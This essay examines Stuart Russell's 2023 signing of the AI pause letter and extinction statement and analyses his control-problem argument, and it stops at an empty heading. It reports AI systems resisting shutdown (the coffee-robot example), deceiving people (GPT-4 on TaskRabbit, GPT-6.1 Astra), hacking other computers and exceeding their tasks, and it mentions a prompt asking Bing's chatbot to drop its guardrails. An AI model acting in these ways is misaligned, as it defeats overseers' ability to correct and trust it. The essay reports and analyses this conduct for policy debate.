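# Stuart Russell and the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

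## Who Stuart Russell is and what he signed in 2023

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a research group working on the safety of advanced AI. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* explains to general readers how people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves.

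In 2023 Russell signed two public appeals about AI. In March he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), whose signers asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two lists of signers overlap, but several of the most prominent people in the industry signed only one.

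### Russell's warnings before 2023

Russell had been warning the public for about nine years by then. In 2014 he published an article in the *Independent* with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* quotes its best-known line, that AI could be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". Russell and his coauthors urged readers only to ask what they could do now to improve the odds, and Moss (2014), announcing the article at Cambridge, described it as a call for more research.

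In July 2023, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that he had spent the past decade researching the control problem, which is how humans can keep power forever over machines more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). His standing in the field mattered as much as his arguments. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth a book.

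In 2022 Russell was not yet asking anyone to stop developing AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) described the momentum towards general-purpose AI as apparently "unstoppable". General-purpose AI, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant dimension. He did not think it was close, and he considered it too optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough to reach it. He also predicted that within a decade the field would move back from end-to-end deep learning, in which engineers train one huge network on raw data, towards systems built from parts that people can understand. That forecast now looks wrong, because the systems that alarmed him a year later were built with end-to-end deep learning.

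In the 2022 essay, Russell argued that researchers should first agree on designs for safe AI, so that legislators have something concrete to regulate. He was less hopeful about enforcement, since a malicious builder could leave the safe design out. He noted that societies in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune* ban intelligent machines altogether, and he hoped for something less drastic. His view of the problem therefore long predated the pause letter. In March 2023 he changed the remedy he backed in public, from research and agreed standards to a halt in the largest training runs.

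### Fixed objectives and the King Midas problem

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or the quickest route to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises, in Ukrainian, an October 2026 interview in which he explained that the model works well in a laboratory, where a robot has few options and its designers can foresee nearly all the consequences. In the open world, however, nobody can write down everything that matters.

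Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for any case in which a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given, with results nobody wanted. In the myth, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. An article from the Future of Life Institute gives the example of a family that asks its household robot for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the family's cat. Its instructions left out the fact that the cat is worth more as a pet than as food, so the robot did this without malfunctioning. This mismatch between the objectives a system pursues and what people want is called misalignment.

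Greater capability makes the mismatch worse. Russell argues, according to Quanta Magazine (2020), that a robot pursuing its reward will try to stop people from switching it off, because it can achieve nothing while it is off. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that a sufficiently capable machine would also acquire physical resources and computing power as a precaution. A competent machine given an incomplete instruction would behave this way even without consciousness or malice.

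His alternative dates from the same year as the *Independent* article. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he thought of it on the Paris Metro, on the way to a choir rehearsal. Designers should build systems that work out with people what those people value, instead of giving the systems an objective and leaving them to pursue it. *Human Compatible* turns this into three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. It learns about them from human behaviour, including choices, requests and commands.

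The mathematical version is a game between a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise a payoff that only the human knows, so it starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these as the human acts. In 2017 Russell and three colleagues proved that such a robot never lowers its expected payoff by letting the human switch it off.

To see why in the kitchen example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot assigns a 95% chance that the family would welcome the dinner (value +1) and a 5% chance that they would be appalled (value −10). Cooking without asking has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so a robot with no way to ask would cook. If it announces the menu first and the family can switch it off, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10, and the expected value rises to 0.95. In general, if *u* is the unknown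 value of an action to the human, the average of max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as both zero and the average of *u*. A robot that is certain of *u*, as every machine in the standard model is, gains nothing from the switch.

The proof assumes that people know what they want and act on it. Russell concedes that real people don't reliably do either. A machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Billions of people also want different things. Their preferences change, and a machine might nudge them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

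Russell's approach also had a practical weakness. In 2023 he told CNN that work on it had "moved ahead quite slowly". He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on it, while tens of billions of dollars were going into systems with fixed objectives. When GPT-4 appeared, his alternative was a research programme with some theorems and no competing product, so he had an obvious reason to want time.

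He has kept to the idea since. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time", Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA reports that he also regretted introducing the term "goal alignment" in 2014, because it leads people to expect machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. A month later, in an interview covered by Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he was still proposing systems that remain uncertain about their goals.

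### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It is a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Later that month researchers at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a report on several weeks of experiments with GPT-4. They wrote that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields without special prompting.

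Russell told CNN that he had been "mostly skeptical" of language models as a route to real intelligence, but that the paper was "a pretty shocking development". He gave weight to the authors' standing and their long access to GPT-4. Microsoft was not a neutral judge, since it was building the model into its Bing search engine. Russell's own conclusion was narrower than the paper's title. He thought language models were one piece of the puzzle of general-purpose AI, and that nobody yet knew which piece or how it fitted with the others.

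The pause letter followed at once. It cites the "Sparks" paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and its footnotes also cite *Human Compatible*. The letter's web page is dated 22 March, but the public heard of it a week later. Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says that Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it that same day. The gap probably reflects an embargo. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that someone shared the embargoed text on social media early, and that pranksters then added false names.

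It is not entirely clear how much Russell contributed to the text. He told CNN, "I wasn't involved in writing the open letter", but the Future of Life Institute, on whose scientific advisory board he has served, says its staff composed the letter "in consultation with" experts such as Bengio and Russell. Both can be true if he commented on a draft that others wrote. He was still closer to the letter than most signers, who first learned of it when the institute asked for their names. The release that AAP carried lists Russell second among the main signers, ahead of Elon Musk.

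The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. In a short preamble, the center says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a brief text should make this easier and show how many experts share the concern.

### The two texts compared

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
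| Date | 22 March 2023 on the page; public notice on 29 March | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | Just under 600 words, plus notes | One sentence of 22 words |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; failing that, a government moratorium; also safety protocols and new regulators | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| Signatures at launch | More than 1,100 | More than 300 |
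| Well-known signers | Russell, Bengio, Musk, Steve Wozniak | Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |

Later counts of the pause letter's signatures differ. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, report over 50,000 within two months. Aguirre (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *The Pause Letter*, gives more than 30,000 after a year, and the institute's page for the letter shows 31,810. The institute's figures are safer to use, given the trouble with false names. The extinction statement had far fewer signatures at launch, just over 300 according to CIO Dive, but the organisers had checked each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

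The two documents differ more in who signed them than in how many did. Anyone could sign the pause letter, and by the end of March over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had supported it. When it appeared, The Decoder found three researchers from Google's DeepMind among the signers and nobody from OpenAI. Two months later the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter. Musk had signed the letter, but he is not among the first fifty names on the statement. Russell and Bengio signed both, and so did one company head, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation firm Stability AI. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023)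 pointed out.

A person can consistently sign one document and refuse to sign the other. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the pause letter. The extinction statement does not call for a pause, and DW noted that it also leaves open what the risks are, how to reduce them and who should do it. The head of a laboratory can therefore believe that AI might kill everyone and still refuse to stop, because they think competitors would carry on regardless or that careful developers should stay ahead. Whether or not that view is sound, it does not contradict the sentence Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed.

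A person could also support the pause letter without expecting a catastrophe, because it raises propaganda, job losses and the power of unelected technology leaders alongside the loss of control. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 people, mostly early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter, and almost none had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause. They wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and consists of people who chose to reply, so the findings can't be generalized to the 30,000 others, but they do show that signing the pause letter did not necessarily mean believing in human extinction.

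## The call for a pause, and whether it could work

### The demand, clause by clause

The pause letter states its main demand, a halt to training, in one sentence, and nearly every part of that sentence leaves something unspecified.

The Future of Life Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. Two days after the letter became public, the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing all runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. OpenAI had kept the computation behind GPT-4 secret, so a rival laboratory could not have told whether its next model would exceed the threshold. Computation is also an imperfect measure, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. EU legislators still adopted it in the AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training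 takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

The letter called for a pause of at least six months. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, this means the pause would last until that condition was met, however long that took. The institute conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

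The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The institute thought this manageable because very few organisations could train such models. But verifying that a company is not training a model requires inspecting its data centres or tracking its chips, and the letter lists the tracking of large pools of computing power among the things still to be created. The pause therefore depended partly on tracking that it was meant to give people time to develop.

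The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not stop quickly. It did not specify which governments, under what law or for how long.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is stricter than the precedent cited in the letter's footnote, the OECD's AI principles, which require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". At the same time, developers were to help policymakers set up new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks for synthetic content and public funding for safety research.

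The letter also says AI development in general should continue. Researchers could keep making existing systems more accurate and transparent, and companies could keep selling them.

### Russell's case for waiting

Russell defended the letter in the *Guardian* on 2 April 2023. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a short notice of the article, he argued that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

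He gave a fuller defence in an interview that the World Economic Forum recorded that spring and released in August. He argued mainly that the technology was moving very fast, governments move slowly, and regulation needed time to catch up. He described the letter as a call to pause the "development and release" of more powerful models. That is slightly broader than its text, in which the signers asked only for a halt to training.

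He supported this with three comparisons, the first of which was with nuclear containment. Building general-purpose AI without solving the control problem, he said, would be like generating electricity from uncontained nuclear explosions because nobody could work out how to build a reactor. The comparison fits in that both technologies need the safeguard before anyone switches them on. But nuclear engineers know what they have to contain and can measure whether it leaks, whereas nobody has an agreed test for whether an AI system is under control. The comparison also concerns a future technology. Russell said in the same interview that GPT-4 did not appear to be general-purpose AI and that he was "not too concerned" about it going rogue. His more immediate worry was misuse, such as a propagandist having a model write a million personally tailored pieces of disinformation "before lunch".

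Russell used Chernobyl to argue that regulation serves the industry's own interests. He said that the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell about tenfold after the 1986 disaster, so leaving an industry unregulated until it has a catastrophe is a way to destroy it. But in the United States, reactor orders had already stopped before 1986, because of rising costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Nuclear power was also regulated before Chernobyl. Russell himself said that it had been from the beginning, and that corners were cut in Chernobyl's design. Chernobyl is good evidence that one accident can damage an industry worldwide, but it also suggests that rules alone are not enough to prevent one.

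The closest precedent for a pause is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. Biologists had voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, and at Asilomar they agreed on the conditions for resuming them. Research flourished afterwards. Russell credited this process with the later ban on heritable changes to the human genome, which he said had "pretty much held up". The main known breach came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. A court in China sent him to prison.

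But the lesson Russell drew from Asilomar counts against the letter. He cited Paul Berg, one of the organisers, who wrote in 2008 that once commercial interests dominate the conversation, it is too late to regulate. In 1975 most of the researchers worked in universities. By 2023, as Russell pointed out, eight of the world's ten biggest companies were technology companies, and they were using their power to prevent regulation. If Berg was right, it was probably too late for AI researchers to repeat what Asilomar had done.

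### The practical objections

Some critics said the letter would ban AI research. Russell called this a misunderstanding, and the text supports him, although a pause would have stopped researchers from studying any model larger than GPT-4.

Others said that nobody can regulate technology. Russell replied that people trust aeroplanes enough to board them because governments regulate their design and the training of pilots. He also rejected the excuse from developers that they could not stop their models from misbehaving, arguing that nobody would accept it if a nuclear operator said it was difficult to stop a plant from exploding. The developers' main method at the time was to have people rate a model's answers, which he compared to saying "bad dog" and hoping. The comparisons with aviation and nuclear power make a strong case for regulating AI but a weaker one for the pause letter, because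 aviation authorities decide which aircraft may carry passengers but do not tell manufacturers to stop designing new ones. Russell also admitted that he was not ready to say which rules governments should write, beyond a few such as a ban on machines impersonating people.

Russell dismissed the objection that China would carry on regardless. He said that a rival's willingness to do something bad is no reason to do it too. He also said that China had just published draft rules so strict that many people read them as a ban on language models, because they required the output to be true and a language model cannot guarantee that. The final rules, in force from August 2023, were milder. They require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempt models that are not offered to the public. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released language models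 used around the world. Russell had attributed the interpretation of the draft rules as a ban to other people, but he relied on it, and it turned out to be wrong.

The Future of Life Institute gave a different answer on China, saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the institute's admission that the safety work would take longer. A longer pause would be more useful for safety, but it would also let a country that keeps going gain more ground.

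Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, objected in an online discussion in April 2023 that a pause would hold back useful progress. Ng argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them halt technologies they do not understand would set a terrible precedent. LeCun was willing to regulate products but saw no sense in slowing research and development. Russell answered this kind of objection in July 2023, when he told senators that "there is no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), because an AI system that harms people is not good AI.

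In the same testimony, Russell put the cash value of general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion or more. If a pause delayed it by six months, the delay would cost about 2.4% of that value, or roughly $340 trillion, at an assumed discount rate of 5% a year. The pause would still be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of losing everything by around two percentage points. So there is a trade-off, and people who disagree about the pause may be disagreeing about whether six months of work could reduce the risk by that much.

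Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, wrote in *TIME* in March 2023 that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by military strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Russell does not seem to have replied to him directly, and in the World Economic Forum interview he did not defend the six-month figure. Russell's own view was stricter than the letter. He said that companies should not develop general-purpose AI at all until they know how to keep control of it, which could take far longer than six months.

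### What the laboratories did

No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July, and Amodei mentioned the launch at the Senate hearing where Russell also testified. Musk, one of the best-known signers, founded an AI company that year.

Russell was more hopeful at the time. Asked in the spring whether there had been a pause, he said that this was "up for debate", and noted that Altman had said OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. Altman's statement was more limited. He had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after the letter. In the meantime it had released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, all improvements on the original GPT-4.

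### From a pause to proof before release

Russell soon turned to rules for releasing AI systems. At the July 2023 hearing he supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency. He also proposed the recall of systems that break the rules and a kill switch that must be activated if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.

In December, in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* for another Senate forum, Russell (2023) reduced this to one principle: developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Because "safe" is too vague to test, he proposed starting with red lines. Developers would have to prove that a system will not replicate itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. If a system crossed a red line, regulators would remove it from the market,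 including every copy of an open-source model.

Taken literally, this rule is more demanding than the pause letter. Russell says the workings of large language models are largely impossible to understand, and nobody can prove that such a system will never defame anyone. The rule would therefore have kept every leading model off the market until someone found a better way to build them. He saw the pressure on developers to find one as an important side effect.

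In October 2025 Russell signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, another open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement avoids two weaknesses of the pause letter, since it sets no time limit and does not tie the halt to a particular model. In his published comment, Russell said the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

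By February 2026, Russell saw governments as the only actors who could stop the race. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he said in New Delhi that month that he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that none could do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. This answers the China objection better than his 2023 reply did, because it accepts that stopping alone may achieve little, but it still requires governments to agree with one another.

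In 2026 OpenAI models crossed Russell's red line on breaking into other computers when they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) identified one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that OpenAI had deactivated another, an unreleased model that it has not named. Russell's rule would have applied to both. In July members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The bill is weaker than Russell's proposal, which would have made shutdown compulsory after a break-in.

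### The industry takes up the argument

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the risk that AI could soon speed up its own development. Like the pause letter, it describes companies as locked in a competition that none dares to leave, but its request is much more cautious. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

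The signers had changed even more than the request. Nobody from OpenAI was among the pause letter's early signers in 2023, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2026 statement. The employees also address the gap in the letter's verification clause. They acknowledge that the world lacks the technical means to pace the whole industry, and they ask for those means first.

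OpenAI then did something like a pause on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, so it had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The interruption was brief. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections and confirmed that the model had reached the critical level.

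Nine days later, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. According to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China, so the objection Russell had dismissed in 2023 was now the US government's position.

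Russell, who had signed the call for a pause three years earlier, criticised Amodei's plan for having companies slow down and hope to finish their safety work in the time gained. InternetUA, summarising his reply in the *Guardian*, reports that he compared this to Boeing launching a new airliner every year in the hope that testing would be complete by then. An aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. The same objection applies to the six-month pause proposed in the letter. His argument also brings him closer than he was in 2023 to LeCun's distinction between research and products, although Russell would set a far higher standard for release.

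Certification also depends on someone being able to carry out the tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it could not properly check whether the final version's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the findings.

At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Russell welcomed in his interview with The Information. It resembles what he had been asking for since 2023, in that a model failed its safety tests and did not reach the public. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers, failed to follow instructions and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. But OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and could have released the model anyway.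 It also stopped only the release, and will keep using the underlying model for research, according to Davis's (2026) summary of the same report.

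## The extinction statement and the argument behind it

Everyone who signed the extinction statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no cause, remedy, probability or date.

The statement presupposes only that the risk is above zero and that people can reduce it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than the roughly seven million COVID-19 deaths that countries have reported. So someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign, as could someone who put the chance at one in two. The signatures are evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but not of how large they thought it was. Two weeks later, in *TASRA*, Russell and his Berkeley colleague Andrew Critch took the statement to imply that AI catastrophes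 short of extinction also deserve serious concern (Critch and Russell, 2023).

Russell set out his own argument in his two Senate statements of 2023. It has five premises:

1. Companies are trying to build general-purpose AI and may succeed soon.
2. Such systems would be more powerful than people.
3. Their objectives may be wrong, and in large language models nobody knows what the objectives are.
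4. A sufficiently capable system has reason to stop people from interfering with its objective.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee that people would stay in control.

Russell concludes that further progress towards general-purpose AI with current methods presents "an unacceptable risk", up to and including extinction. This does not mean that extinction is likely, just as a warning that nobody has inspected a bridge is not a prediction that it will fall.

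### How close general-purpose AI is

In July 2023 Russell told senators that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought general-purpose AI was much closer than previously estimated. He cited the investor Ian Hogarth, who had counted eight organisations raising $20 billion to develop general-purpose AI in the first three months of 2023. That was about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. Hinton, who had once thought general-purpose AI was 30 to 50 years away or longer, now estimated 5 to 20 years.

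Some critics thought the companies were taking the wrong approach. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her coauthors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely words without understanding them. Russell partly agreed. He said that nobody thinks a page from a book is intelligent, even though the sentences on it are, and that nobody knew where language models lay between the page and a human being. But he told CNN that a language model was "more than just a parrot".

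He himself listed many weaknesses in the models. They had no memory beyond the text they were given. They passed every input through a fixed number of layers, so they could not use more computation on a harder problem, and they still got long additions wrong. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were missing, including a consistent internal model of the world and a way to plan over long periods.

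Russell wanted governments to prepare anyway, because breakthroughs are hard to predict. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's argument only required that nobody could rule out a similarly quick success in AI, though one anecdote is weak evidence and some breakthroughs that people expected in AI did not come.

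Developers have since overcome several of the weaknesses he listed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can work longer on a harder problem even though it has a fixed number of layers. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes Russell as saying in July 2026 that such models "in principle, have no formal limits". The parrot objection is now hard to maintain, though it was reasonable in 2023, and the first premise is much stronger than it was when Russell testified.

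### Whether greater ability means greater power

For the second premise, Russell relied on Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Russell compared this warning to an email from aliens saying they would arrive in 50 years, and joked that the reply was "Humanity is currently out of the office."

Russell argued that an AI system could do great damage without a body or weapons. AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis, and hire people to do the rest. In December he added that they might gain access to missile systems and autonomous weapons.

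Russell's own research group found some evidence against this premise. It showed that an average human player, using an unusual but legal style, could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. A machine can therefore do very well on the usual measures and still have a serious weakness, and people might find one in a machine that had escaped their control. This is not much of a defence, though, because the researchers found the weakness by training another program against a Go program over a huge number of games, and nobody would get that much practice against a system that was already resisting them.

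### Whether language models have goals

Russell's main worry about machines with fixed objectives is the King Midas problem. He gives social media algorithms as an early example. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can also gradually change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. His evidence came from theory and simulations. He said the companies had refused outside researchers the access they would need for large experiments.

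He considered language models worse because nobody chose their goals. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write for a purpose, such as winning an election, selling something or persuading someone to marry them. He reasoned that a system that imitates people well may learn to pursue similar purposes, just as a model trained on several languages learns to keep to one at a time. Something in a conversation would then activate one of these purposes, and the model would choose words that serve it.

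His example was "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. In February 2023 it told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Sydney gave him some advice, then went back to love and continued for pages. Russell said that something Roose wrote had activated a "marry me" goal. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, after which the chatbot started again with no memory of the conversation.

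The rival explanation is that Sydney was continuing a pattern of text. Russell recalled in the World Economic Forum interview that Roose had asked the chatbot to disregard its guardrails and give free rein to its dark side. In plenty of fiction, a machine confesses forbidden feelings when someone invites it to. Once the conversation included a few declarations of love, another became the most likely continuation. Language models are prone to repeating themselves in this way, and lines like "You're you, and I'm me" look more like repetition than an attempt to persuade.

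Russell admitted that other explanations were possible, though he thought his own was the natural one. A system with a goal should change its tactics when they fail, whereas a system stuck in a loop should repeat itself. Sydney's return to the subject of love after discussing rakes fits Russell's explanation, but its repetition fits a loop, so one transcript isn't enough to choose between them. The success of Microsoft's five-prompt limit doesn't settle the question either, because under both explanations the earlier conversation sustains the behaviour.

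The difference matters less once a model can act. If a model playing a jealous lover has access to email, it may write to the wife whether or not it has any goals. But Russell's account is also partly reassuring, because goals copied from millions of writers conflict with each other and so don't give the system a single objective to pursue against humanity. He noted that the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

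That reassurance has weakened since 2023, because models are no longer trained only by imitation. Gardels describes models that learn from "verified rewards", where developers automatically check whether the model has achieved a result and reward it if it has. This brings back the fixed objectives of the standard model.

Russell also said that GPT-4 had shown "deliberate deception" in a test, because it told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose analysis *Modern-day Ghost Stories* discusses, objected that human testers had given the model a great deal of help. Her objection undermines the claim that GPT-4 devised the scheme by itself, but the model did still produce the lie.

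### Whether machines would seek power

LeCun disputes the fourth premise. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers need not build it into machines.

Russell replied in an online debate that autumn that nobody has to build it in. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 1 and that there is a 5% chance of someone switching the robot off on the way. The robot can expect a reward of 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so it disables the switch, although it has no desire for power.

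LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch would be enough to deter the robot, because disabling it would then be worth only 0.9. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 20%, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.8, and the robot would disable it despite the penalty. The designers have to set every penalty correctly for situations they may not foresee, which is the difficulty Russell's third premise describes.

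Russell has the stronger argument in this exchange for machines built on the standard model. But he does not think power-seeking is inevitable, since he has spent years on a design meant to avoid it, in which the machine is uncertain what people want. Critch and Russell say this design reduces the machine's incentive to deceive people or resist being switched off, but can still fail if the designers get its parameters wrong.

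According to Russell, LeCun also accused him and others in spring 2023 of being "prophets of doom." "We're not predicting doom," Russell replied. "We're saying we need to work on containment." The extinction statement, which he signed soon afterwards, supports him on this point because it contains no prediction.

### How certain safety has to be

In the summaries of both Senate statements, Russell says that nobody knows how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that general-purpose AI would remain safe. Taken literally, this standard is too strong, because no technology meets it. Even aviation regulators, who are among the strictest, accept an aircraft system if its catastrophic failures are expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

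Later in the July testimony, Russell uses a weaker standard. He says engineers have designs with "reasonably guaranteed safety properties" for nuclear reactors but not for AI. His argument needs only this standard, which the methods of 2023 did not meet. He wrote that if those methods were reactors, they would leak continuously and explode frequently.

There is still a good reason to hold AI to a stricter safety standard than aircraft. After a crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers correct the design, but Russell points out that once people lose control of a more powerful system, they do not get it back. He also wants people to keep control forever, and over that long a period even small risks add up. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. The yearly risk would need to be low and keep falling, but it would not need to be zero, so the standard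 is demanding but not absurd. If the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

In practice the estimates are so high that the word "absolute" hardly matters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Russell said in July 2026 that the heads of the leading AI companies variously put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50%. These figures are personal judgments, whereas an aircraft's failure rate is based on tests and accident records. But a regulator would not certify an aircraft if the manufacturer could offer only a guess of 10%.

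In an October 2026 interview reported by InternetUA, Russell called complete alignment unattainable and rejected the idea that alignment is a one-off job after which people can leave the system to run by itself. He does not conclude that a safe machine is impossible, because his approach relies on the machine remaining open to correction rather than on its goals matching people's exactly. Nor does his view imply that extinction is likely. People's goals are not completely aligned either, and they live together with the help of laws and the ability to stop each other.

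### The missing route to extinction

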